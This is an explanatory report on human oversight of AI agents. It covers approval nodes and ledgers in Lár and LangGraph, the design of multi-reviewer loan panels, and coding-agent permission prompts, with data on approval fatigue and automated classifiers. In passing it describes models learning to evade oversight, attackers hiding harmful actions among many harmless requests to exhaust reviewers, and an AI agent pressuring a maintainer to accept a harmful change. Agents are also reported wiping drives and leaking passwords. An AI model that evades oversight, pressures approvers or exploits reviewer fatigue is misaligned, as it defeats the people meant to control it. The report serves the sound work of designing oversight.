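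Before signing its files, Lár removes fields that the developer has marked as personal, such as names, dates of birth and account numbers. This protects applicants' privacy but can also remove evidence of a mistake. If the model has confused two companies with similar names and Lár has removed the name field, an auditor may be unable to see the mix-up that the reviewer should have noticed.

### What the signature proves

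Lár protects the ledger and the run log with HMAC-SHA256, a method for detecting changes to a file. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different number. A hash alone offers little protection, because a forger could alter the file and compute a new one. HMAC therefore mixes in a secret key K:

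HMAC(K, m) = SHA-256((K ⊕ opad) ‖ SHA-256((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the content of the file, ‖ joins two strings end to end, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns as long as the padded key. The outer hash prevents a forger from adding text to the end of a signed file and computing a valid code for the longer version. To verify a file, a program recomputes the code with the same key and compares the two codes.

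Lár's *Compliance & Safety* instructs auditors to obtain the company's secret key and run a verification script. But anyone who can verify a file this way can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Suppose a bank and its risk officer later disagree about whether the officer approved a loan. A valid code rules out changes by someone without the key, such as an outside hacker who reached only the stored files, but not changes by the bank's own staff, who may be the people under investigation. It also can't prove who made the decision, since the program signs the record and the officer has no key of their own.

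Lár's reference implementation uses the signing key "change-me-in-prod" unless the operator sets another. The documentation tells operators to load a key from a secure store, but if they don't, anyone who has read the documentation can change "approve" to "reject" and sign the result. An auditor should therefore start by checking whether the default key verifies the signature.

A valid code doesn't show that the ledger is complete. A copy of the ledger saved before an embarrassing approval was recorded would still pass the check, because its contents match its code. Lár's pages describe the records as both "immutable" and "tamper-evident". "Tamper-evident" is more accurate, provided the person tampering doesn't have the key.

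A different kind of signature, with a private key for each reviewer, would tie a decision more closely to a person. But a signature can show only which key produced a record, not whether the key's holder had the authority to approve the action, according to Schrock (2026) in *Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence*, an informational draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force. For example, a junior analyst's signature on a €500,000 loan could be genuine but worthless to the bank because the analyst had no authority to approve the loan.

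### What the EU law paper asks for

Nannini and colleagues give a strong argument for the node's basic design. A language model may learn to evade oversight from examples in its training text or because evasion earned rewards during training. It may then evade oversight even when instructed not to. They conclude that oversight has to constrain the model from outside. Lár's node fits this advice well, as long as every path to the risky action passes through the node and a rejection sends the workflow to a different step.

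They also argue that a company must be able to show that people oversaw the system while it was in use, not just describe its design. The company's records should include the notification sent to the responsible person, that person's decision and reasons, and the chain of evidence from the proposed action through the risk assessment to the outcome. In a passage that Lár quotes, they call software for keeping such records a missing "fourth tier" in the market for AI governance tools. Lár offers the AuthorityLedger as that tier.

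Together, the ledger and the run log cover most of the items. But the AuthorityRecord's listed fields don't include the time of the notification, so an auditor can't tell from the record whether the officer took ten seconds or an hour to respond. They also don't include a run number. If a bank decides several loans in quick succession, an auditor would have to match records to runs by timestamp or by the copied values, from which Lár may have removed the client's identifier.

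Another demand concerns authority, which Nannini and colleagues distinguish from permission. Permission means blocking disallowed actions, while authority means that the right person makes an informed judgement before a consequential action. The software should therefore determine who in the organisation may decide a case and how far that power extends. Lár's documented node has no login step and no check that a risk officer may approve €500,000. The project mentions a way to write rules such as "only user A can approve tool B", but such a rule works only if the program can reliably identify user A.

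This could also be unfair to the reviewer. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. When the recorded identity comes from a settings file, the blame could even fall on someone who never saw the case.

The amount of oversight should also depend on the individual case. In the paper's example, a credit score close to the cut-off needs more attention than a clear one because the outcome is more likely to be wrong. According to the paper, no existing software met this requirement as of April 2026. Lár's risk scorer is an attempt to meet it, but it relies partly on the model's own estimate of its confidence. Lár also lists its notices to third parties as its form of real-time oversight. Nannini and colleagues use that term for people who monitor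 an action and can intervene while it is happening, but a notice to a loan applicant doesn't enable anyone to intervene.

Finally, they want the software to pause only the steps that depend on the pending decision. Otherwise the delays would give companies a reason to cut back on oversight. Once the decision arrives, the program should reassess the paused steps against current data before running them. Lár's node stops the whole run and is advertised as resuming later from exactly the saved state. This makes the run easier to reproduce, but the developer has to add a step to update old data.

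Even a system that matched the paper perfectly might not comply with the law. Smith calls it a working paper in a post also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and its interpretation of the EU AI Act dates from when most of the technical standards were still confidential drafts. Lár's pages call the paper definitive, describe Lár as the first framework ready for the Act, and state that the HumanJuryNode satisfies the Act's human oversight requirement. The project's disclaimer, however, says that using Lár "does not automatically guarantee compliance" and that organisations are solely responsible for legal review and for assessing their systems. The project compares the framework to a flight recorder and emergency brakes, and leaves the organisation to supply a safe model and responsible reviewers.

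## Building a real panel in a workflow

LangGraph's basic pause returns a single answer, as Lár's node does. To get answers from a panel, a LangGraph run can either hold several pauses at once or use one pause that waits while a separate service collects the votes. The two designs behave very differently when a reviewer is late.

### Why a resumed step starts again

To pause a run, a developer calls `interrupt()` inside a node. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the call stops the node early by raising an exception, which programs normally use to signal errors. A checkpointer saves the state under the run's thread identifier. When a reviewer answers, the calling program restarts the graph with the same identifier and a resume command that contains the answer. A different identifier would start a new, empty run.

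When a paused LangGraph workflow resumes, it runs the whole node again from the start, and this time `interrupt()` returns the reviewer's answer. Any code above the call therefore runs twice. If the node emails the reviewer before it pauses, the reviewer gets a second invitation after voting. *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, reports duplicate log lines on every resume.

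Duplicate votes are more serious. Suppose a developer puts three `interrupt()` calls in one node, one for each reviewer, and adds each vote to a database as soon as it arrives. The line that saves the first vote runs again when the second and third votes come in. The database then holds three copies of the first vote, two of the second and one of the third. If the first reviewer approves and the second rejects, counting rows at that point gives two approvals.

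LangGraph also matches answers to calls by their order. If the first reviewer answers and then declares a conflict of interest, and the code skips that reviewer's question on the rerun, LangGraph will treat the first reviewer's answer as the second reviewer's.

The remedy is to make each step idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. The program can save a vote under a key made of the case and the reviewer, so that a second save overwrites the first. LangChain also suggests putting notices and similar actions in their own node. Another option, from a reply to Anthony, is to keep a marker in the state showing that the notice has gone out. The program has to set that marker in an earlier node or an outside database, because LangGraph doesn't save a paused node's updates until the node finishes.

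A paused run is only as durable as the checkpointer's storage. LangChain supplies an in-memory checkpointer for experiments and others that use a database. It also offers three settings for when to save, including "sync", which writes every checkpoint before the next step starts, and "exit", which saves only when the run ends or pauses. With "exit", a new run that crashes before then has no checkpoint. A bank should therefore log each loan application in its own database before starting the graph.

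None of this establishes who voted. Since version 1.2.12, a developer can require answers in a set form, such as a yes-or-no field and a note, but the surrounding application still has to authenticate the reviewer. A program with access to the saved state can also edit it and attribute the change to any node. LangGraph keeps the earlier checkpoint, so the edit can be detected, but the run continues as if that node had produced the value.

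### A branch for each reviewer

One way to build a panel is to give each reviewer a branch of the graph. After the AI makes its recommendation, LangGraph starts three nodes in parallel, and each calls `interrupt()`. This leaves three pending interrupts, each with its own identifier. The calling program resumes the run with a map from each identifier to that reviewer's answer, and a later node counts the votes.

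LangChain's example answers all the pauses in one call, but real reviewers answer hours apart. In the LangChain forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked about a similar problem with scientific computing jobs that finish at different times. A respondent who tested version 1.2.9 found that LangGraph accepts one answer and leaves the other pauses in place if the program includes the identifier of the pause it is answering. When several pauses are pending, an answer without an identifier causes an error.

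The run as a whole, however, doesn't continue until the last reviewer answers. LangGraph runs nodes in rounds, called super-steps, and doesn't start the next round while a node in the current one is waiting. If the compliance officer vetoes a loan on Monday and another reviewer is away until Friday, the counting node can't act on the veto until Friday. An outside timer has to supply an answer for anyone who misses the deadline.

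The same tests showed that LangGraph can count the votes too early. If the compliance branch has one more step than the others and the developer draws a separate arrow from each branch to the counting node, LangGraph runs that node twice, first without the compliance vote and then with it, and reports no error. The developer can instead make the node wait for all three branches, but then it never runs if the program skips one, for instance because a reviewer has a conflict of interest. The respondent recommends a setting called `defer`, which runs the node once, when nothing else is pending.

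Three branches that write to the same field cause an error unless the developer specifies how to combine the values, for example by appending them to a list. After one of three answers had come in, the list of pending pauses still showed all three, so reminders based on it would also go to reviewers who have already voted. The program also has to queue answers that arrive at the same time, because simultaneous resumes of one thread can overwrite each other.

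### One pause and an outside ballot

Alternatively, the votes can stay outside the graph until the panel has finished. One node creates a ballot in a database and saves the ballot's ID in the state. The next node calls `interrupt()` once. A separate voting service authenticates the reviewers, shows them the file, stores their votes and tracks the deadline. When the ballot closes, the service calculates the result and resumes the graph. The interrupted node reads the result from the database, and a router chooses the next step.

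LangChain gives similar advice for approvals that an external system handles. The resume command should indicate only that someone has returned to the run, and the node should look up the actual decision. If the decision is still pending, the node should pause again. This protects against mistaken or forged answers, because someone who sends "approved" to the thread can't release the loan without also changing the ballot.

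Louis describes a mixture of the two designs in *Best Pattern for "Batch" Human Review with Multiple LangGraph Workers?*. Several AI workers paused to ask for missing evidence, often for the same item. A separate service collected their questions, merged the duplicates, obtained the human answers and resumed all the workers with one map of the answers. Louis also found that if a developer limits how many branches run at once, LangGraph still runs all of them before it reports any pause. The first reviewer's question may therefore have to wait for the slowest branch.

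When several people vote on one proposal, the outside ballot is usually the better design because the service can close early, replace an absent reviewer or keep votes hidden without changes to the graph. Its main drawback is that a second system has to stay in sync with the first. If the service saves a result and crashes before it resumes the graph, the loan will stay pending forever, so a scheduled job should look for closed ballots whose runs are still paused.

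### A €500,000 loan with three votes

Suppose an AI recommends granting a client €500,000. The bank asks a front-office analyst, a back-office analyst and a compliance officer to vote "grant" or "refuse", and uses an outside ballot:

```
rule loan-panel, version 4:
    seats    = front_office, back_office, compliance
    quorum   = 3 votes            # abstaining does not fill a seat
    deadline = 48 hours after opening

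node open_ballot:
    create_if_absent(case, version, evidence_hash, rule)
    invite_once(case, version, seats)

node wait_for_panel:
    interrupt(case)               # the run stops here
    return saved_result(case, version)

service close_ballot:             # runs outside the graph
    when all seats have voted, or at the deadline:
        if compliance = refuse:                     REFUSED
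        else if votes < quorum:                     EXPIRED
        else if front_office and back_office agree: THEIR VOTE
        else:                                       ESCALATE
        save the result once, then resume the thread
```

Until the ballot closes, the service shows no reviewer anyone else's vote, which prevents the cascades described earlier.

The loan needs two approvals, and both must come from the credit analysts. The compliance officer can veto the loan, but a "grant" from compliance means only that there is no legal objection. If it counted as one of the two approvals, a single credit analyst could release the money. The rule also fits BaFin's default that both the front office and the back office approve a loan.

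If the panel hasn't cast three votes by the deadline, the client doesn't get the loan. The service stores this result as "expired" rather than "refused", so that the bank doesn't tell a client that its analysts judged the business too risky when one of them just didn't vote because they were on holiday.

The ballot opens on Monday at 09:00. The front-office analyst reads the AI's summary and votes "grant" at 10:05. The compliance officer checks the client's owners and votes "grant" at 14:20. The back-office analyst opens the original accounts at 15:02, finds that the client has guaranteed another firm's debts, and votes "refuse" at 15:51. The service has three votes, no veto and two analysts who disagree. It saves the result "ESCALATE" and resumes the thread, and the router sends the case to the head of credit. The head reads the file and votes before seeing the analysts' reasons, and may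 then revise the vote. The head refuses because of the note about the guarantee, so the run goes to the refusal letter and never reaches the payment node.

It matters a great deal whether the head of credit sees those reasons. In the earlier example, each independent reviewer rejected 40% of wrong recommendations. Given 100 wrong recommendations to lend, two such analysts would both refuse 16, both grant 36 and disagree on 48. If the head is no better than they are and never learns their reasons, the head would stop another 19 of those 48. That makes 35 in total, which is no better than the earlier majority of three.

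The bank could refuse every loan on which the analysts disagree. This would stop 64 of the 100 errors but turn down 88 of the 900 good loans, whereas an equally skilled head breaking the ties would turn down 7. If a bad loan costs ten times as much as a lost good one, refusing all the disputed loans is better unless the head catches at least 83% of the errors among them. A head who reads a precise note about a hidden guarantee might well catch that many, but one who has only the AI's summary probably wouldn't.

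### What to store about each vote

An auditor who saw only the result would learn little about how the panel reached it. The table shows a fuller vote record, with the back-office analyst's vote as an example.

| Field | Example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Case and proposal version | Loan 4711, version 1 | Identifies the exact terms |
| Evidence fingerprint | SHA-256 hash of the file on screen | Tests whether a stored file is the one the analyst had |
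| Reviewer | Staff number, confirmed at login | Links the vote to a person |
| Role and authority | Back office, loans up to €1 million | Shows whether the person could decide this case |
| Vote | Refuse | Allows a recount |
| Reason | Guarantee for another firm's debts, in the notes to the accounts | Points to evidence that others can check |
| Invited, opened, decided | 09:00, 15:02, 15:51 | Gives an upper limit on reading time |
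| AI recommendation visible | Yes, from the start | Shows whether the analyst judged independently of it |
| Rule version | loan-panel, version 4 | Allows a recount under the right rule |
| Signature | Made with the analyst's own key | Detects later changes |

The bank has to keep the documents as well as their hashes, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The recorded forty-nine minutes don't prove that the analyst studied the accounts, because the file may have stayed open during a meeting. But if someone opened a 200-page file ten seconds before voting, the record is good evidence that they didn't read it.

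If the AI recommendation was visible from the start, the bank can't tell whether it changed the analyst's mind. A better version of the service would collect a provisional vote before showing the recommendation, so the bank could measure automation bias as described earlier.

Each reviewer signs with a private key, ideally kept on a small device they carry, and the bank publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one, so the bank can't forge votes as it could with Lár's shared key. The signature has to cover every other field. If an analyst signed only the word "grant", someone could copy the signature to a different loan.

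A signature doesn't protect a reviewer from a misleading screen. If the voting page displays a loan of €50,000 but sends the device a record for €500,000 to sign, the analyst will have validly signed for the wrong amount. A device that shows the amount on its own display makes this harder.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a simpler safeguard in its multi-party approval service, which requires several people to approve sensitive operations on a customer's account. Since February 2026, according to AWS (2026), approvers have had to enter a six-digit code sent by email before their vote counts. This is meant to stop an identity administrator from resetting an approver's login and voting in that person's name. The code shows that the voter had access to the approver's email, but an outsider can't verify it years later, as they could a signature.

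### Sealed votes and chained logs

A voting service can keep votes blind simply by not displaying them. Reviewers then have to trust whoever runs the service, since an administrator could look up the early votes and pass them on. Commit-and-reveal voting removes the need for this trust. Each reviewer's own device chooses a long random number r and sends the service only a commitment:

c = SHA-256(case ‖ version ‖ reviewer ‖ vote ‖ r)

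Once all the commitments are in, each device sends the vote and r. The service recomputes each hash, and a match proves that the reviewer hasn't changed the vote after committing. Without r, an administrator could uncover a committed vote by hashing "grant" and "refuse" and seeing which one matched. The formula includes the reviewer's name so that nobody can copy a colleague's commitment and later repeat the colleague's reveal as their own.

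The scheme has a weakness at the second stage. If the front-office analyst has committed to "grant" and then sees the other analyst's refusal, they can withhold r, which leaves the panel one vote short, and the loan expires. The service should record this as a withheld vote, not an absence. It could also ask each device to deposit an encrypted copy of r with an independent party, who opens it at the deadline. Most banks would probably find ordinary hidden votes sufficient, and neither method stops two reviewers from discussing the case privately.

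Signatures can show that each surviving record is genuine, but they can't show that a record is missing. A hash-chained log addresses this by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

If someone deletes the back-office analyst's refusal, every later hash changes. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute all the hashes or cut off the most recent entries. The bank should therefore send the latest hash to an outside auditor regularly, perhaps every evening. The auditor can then detect any later change to the entries covered by that hash. The chain can't be used to detect votes that never entered the log, so each reviewer should get a receipt containing their entry's hash.

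### Conflicts, absences and substitutes

Separation of duties means that the person who requests an action can't also approve it. Products differ in whether they enforce this. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, lets project owners require an approval before new software goes live, but according to its *Deployments and environments*, preventing people from approving their own deployments is optional. In North Pole Security's approval feature, the requester automatically counts as the first approver, so requiring two approvers means that one other person looks at the request.

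With AI agents, the requester can be hard to identify. If an agent submits the loan under its own account, a check that compares account names won't stop the employee who started the agent from voting. The record should name the person the agent acts for, and the service should bar that person from all three seats.

A reviewer who had no part in the request may still have a conflict of interest. If the back-office analyst's partner works for the client, the analyst should say so before opening the file, and the service should record the withdrawal and invite a substitute. A reviewer who abstains, by contrast, is eligible to vote but can't decide, perhaps for lack of expertise. In a system that only needs two approvals, abstaining has the same effect as refusing. It can also cancel a veto by accident. If two analysts' approvals were enough without a compliance vote, the bank could pay out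 a loan that nobody had checked for legal problems. The loan rule prevents this by requiring a vote from all three seats, so a substitute replaces any reviewer who abstains.

The bank should name substitutes for each role in advance, and the service might invite one if a reviewer hasn't responded after 24 hours. The employee who wants the loan mustn't choose the substitute, because they could pick the most lenient one. Each seat has one vote, so if the original reviewer returns after the substitute has voted, the service has to reject the late vote.

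Some reviewers stop responding. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* defines approvers as inactive if they have missed two or more requests or can no longer log in. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to find them by running test approvals before a real request depends on them (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). These tests check whether approvers respond, but not whether they would notice a mistake.

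Someone also has to control the list of reviewers and the voting rule. At AWS, an administrator who wants to change the threshold or replace an approver needs the existing team's approval. A bank needs a similar restriction, because otherwise a manager could lower the threshold instead of persuading the panel. Each ballot should also keep the version of the rule it opened with, so that a change on Tuesday can't alter the result of Monday's vote.

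### When the proposal changes after a vote

If the front-office analyst has approved €500,000 at 6% interest and the client then asks for €600,000, the analyst's earlier vote should not count for the new loan. For external approvals, LangChain advises submitting a changed request as a new job rather than rewriting the original through the resume command. The service compares the fingerprint of the current proposal and evidence with the one on the ballot. If they differ, it voids the ballot, raises the version number and invites all three reviewers again.

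Software teams face the same problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that someone can "hijack" an approved pull request by adding unapproved content. Project owners can make GitHub dismiss approvals when new code arrives. An older version of that page explains that GitHub records the exact set of changes at the moment of approval and dismisses the approval if that set changes. GitHub also used to combine approvals from separate pull requests, so code could enter a protected branch without an approved request. A bank would be doing the same if it added one analyst's vote for a €300,000 loan to another's vote for €500,000. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced the end of this practice.

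A reviewer can also change the proposal. LangGraph lets a person edit the AI's output when they resume a run, which is convenient with a single reviewer. On a panel, an analyst who reduces the loan to €300,000 has made a new proposal, and the others have to vote on it. The service should keep the votes on the void ballot sealed, or the second round won't be blind.

The difficult part is deciding which changes should void a ballot. If correcting the client's postcode does, reviewers will get many repeat requests and may begin to approve them without reading. The fingerprint should therefore cover the amount, the terms, the evidence and the AI recommendation, but not contact details. Facts outside the file can change too, so the payment node should open a new ballot if it rereads the client's data and finds that the client's position has materially worsened.

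### Which products count votes

Several products have approval steps that could replace a custom ballot, but some accept the first approval even when the customer has listed several reviewers.

| Product | What allows the action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | A set number of approvals | Rejected after 24 hours |
| GitHub pull requests | A set number of approvals | Code stays unmerged |
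| GitHub deployments | First approval from any required reviewer | Job fails after 30 days |
| North Pole Security | A set number, including the requester | Rejected after a time the customer sets |
| Conductor's human task | One response | Keeps waiting |

AWS has the most complete voting system of these. It requires a team to have at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* gives the example of a team with five approvers and a threshold of three. The operation runs as soon as the third approval arrives, without waiting for the other two approvers. AWS checks at that point that the requester still has permission for the operation, and a lender should do the same.

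This rule favours quick reviewers. Someone who spends an hour on the details may find that three colleagues have already approved. Like the majority rule in the earlier example, it can also stop fewer errors than one reviewer would alone. The rule makes more sense for AWS's purpose, which is security, because a thief who steals one approver's account, or a single dishonest employee, can't reach the threshold. A bank that wants to catch an AI's mistakes needs the opposite rule, where a small number of refusals can stop the loan.

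GitHub's pull requests come closer to a veto. In the 2021 version of GitHub's *About branch protection rules*, a reviewer with administrator rights could block a change by requesting corrections, even if others had approved it. But if that reviewer was unavailable, anyone with permission to edit the code could dismiss the objection. A compliance veto on a loan should be harder to remove, so only a substitute from the compliance department should be able to dismiss it.

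A GitHub deployment needs only one approval, however many reviewers the owner lists. A longer list makes it more likely that somebody is available, but it doesn't add a second check. According to an older version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job fails if nobody approves it within 30 days.

Conductor, an open-source workflow engine, has a human task that closely resembles LangGraph's pause. Conductor's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a run that survives server restarts and resumes when one person responds, with no vote count. In its sample for review before an action, the action directly follows the human task. No step reads the reviewer's answer, so the developer has to add that step, as with Lár's node. In another sample, a person reviews the action only after it has taken place, and only if the model's confidence is below 0.8 or the amount is above 1,000. That may suit a draft report,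 which people can still correct, but the bank would already have paid out a €500,000 loan.

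## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands. A developer using one may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions in a day, each smaller than the single €500,000 loan the bank's panel voted on, and usually makes them alone.

### How a coding agent asks

A permission prompt in a coding agent is a human jury node with a single voter. The user gives the agent a task, such as fixing a failing test. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to read a file, change a file or run a command. A program called the harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times. Before some calls, the harness pauses and shows the user the command or proposed change. The user can typically approve it once, approve it and all similar ones in future, or reject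 it.

Harnesses differ in when they ask for approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a file in the project folder, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Most harnesses decide whether to ask about a command by matching its text against lists of patterns, so listing files may need no approval while deleting them does.

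Permission prompts are probably the most heavily used human gate on AI agents, because coding agents have millions of users and act so often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and every command by default, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, largely because of evidence that users weren't reading them.

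### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that users were careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of commands were safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to measure how often people reject dangerous commands. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They were also working in a practice environment, where a destructive command could do little damage, so developers may take more care with their own files. Anthropic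 was also studying its own product, and it published the results in support of a change it was making.

Human reviewers also added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. If they had caught them at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. Letting either the tester or the check veto a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

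Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems, because users can reject a plan just to revise it.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without close review. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, as the share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for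 how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve.

### Automatic approval and uninformative prompts

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or were open to such misuse. Agents had wiped drives, overwritten work and leaked passwords. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The 105 reports don't give a failure rate for human review, because people rarely publish a report when a prompt prevents damage.

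According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. Some of these permissions are much broader than they look. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python to run without a prompt. Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

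Uninformative prompts are a problem even for users who read every one. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a working program. If the project includes a malicious third-party component, the same command can read the user's private login key, but the prompt looks the same. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show the raw command on a single line.

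Showing fewer permission prompts might help a tired user, but it wouldn't help one who can't tell from the prompt what a command does. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same prompt wouldn't help either, just as extra analysts couldn't find a guarantee that was missing from the loan file.

### Attention as a limited supply

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who works well up to a certain number of requests and then tires. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

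r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, has a 50% chance at the 50th, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, that all requests are equally tiring and that the reviewer doesn't recover between them.

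In this study, Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, most of them chosen to be difficult, and had a language model score their risk. Three AI personas, which stood in for reviewers with different attitudes to risk, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. No human reviewers took part, and Turan simulated reviewer fatigue. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. This kind of result follows from the assumption that attention falls with load, so the simulation can't establish what share of actions is best to send to real people.

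A smaller example shows how the effect arises. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and a filter sends the riskiest to a reviewer who can check 25. The requests arrive as the agent works, so the dangerous ones are spread evenly among them.

| Requests sent | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of a catch | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
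| 25 | 8 | 100% | 8.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |

A reviewer who gets 100 requests instead of 25 sees two more dangerous actions but catches fewer in total. The 75 extra requests are mostly harmless, and they take the reviewer's attention away from the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's experiment provides some of the human evidence missing from the model. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. The relative decline is similar to the one Turan assumed, but the testers started at 17%, not 100%. If real users are like them, limiting the number of prompts would at best bring the catch rate back to about 17%.

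Attackers can also exploit fatigue by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a filter that sent 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until there were about 100 harmless actions. Approvers may also face more direct pressure. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept a harmful change, though the institute reported in October that no harm resulted.

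### Asking less often and showing more

In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology consulted companies on the security of AI agents. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

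| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10 | 54% |
| Rules that the participant wrote in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Some may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it. They spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so the experiment couldn't test whether fewer prompts help over a long day.

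A tool can reduce prompts by learning from past approvals, but those approvals may not show what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They also recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone.

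Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so that the user reviews effects instead of commands. The agent can run `cargo build` without a prompt, but if the command tries to read the login key, YoloFS stops it and asks the user, because nobody can undo a leak. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed or deleted. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The tests didn't establish whether a real user would notice the remaining damage in the list.

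Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing the changes helps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which display changes line by line, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. The reason may simply be that careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

Reviewing actions in a batch also lets the software put the riskiest first. If the reviewer in our example received all 100 requests together, sorted by risk, they would catch 9.0 of the ten dangerous actions instead of 5.6. Batch review works only for actions that can wait or that the user can undo.

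An organisation could also cap each person's load and share the requests among several people. In the model, four reviewers who each take 25 of the 100 requests catch all ten dangerous actions. If all four review all 100, and any of them can veto an action, they catch about 8.2, even if their errors are independent, because they all get tired. These results assume that fresh reviewers catch every dangerous action. If they instead start by catching 17%, as in Anthropic's test, and tire at the same rate, they catch only 1.7 dangerous actions when they share the requests and about 3.1 when they all review everything. Sharing the requests is therefore better when fresh reviewers are reliable, but not when they miss most dangerous actions.

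### When a filter clears the wrong case

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks, while a language model assesses commands and other riskier actions. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets manual prompts again after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The check may approve an action that the user would have rejected, and the user will never see it. In an early evaluation, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) without agreeing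 to overwrite the project's history. The user is best placed to judge whether they consented, and some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had rejected the action at a prompt.

Even so, a filter with these error rates may be better than asking for approval of every action. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions, and let about two through. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if they reviewed everything. A person who reviewed all 10,000 would have to catch more than 83% of the dangerous ones to do better than the filter, and the testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught 13.6%.

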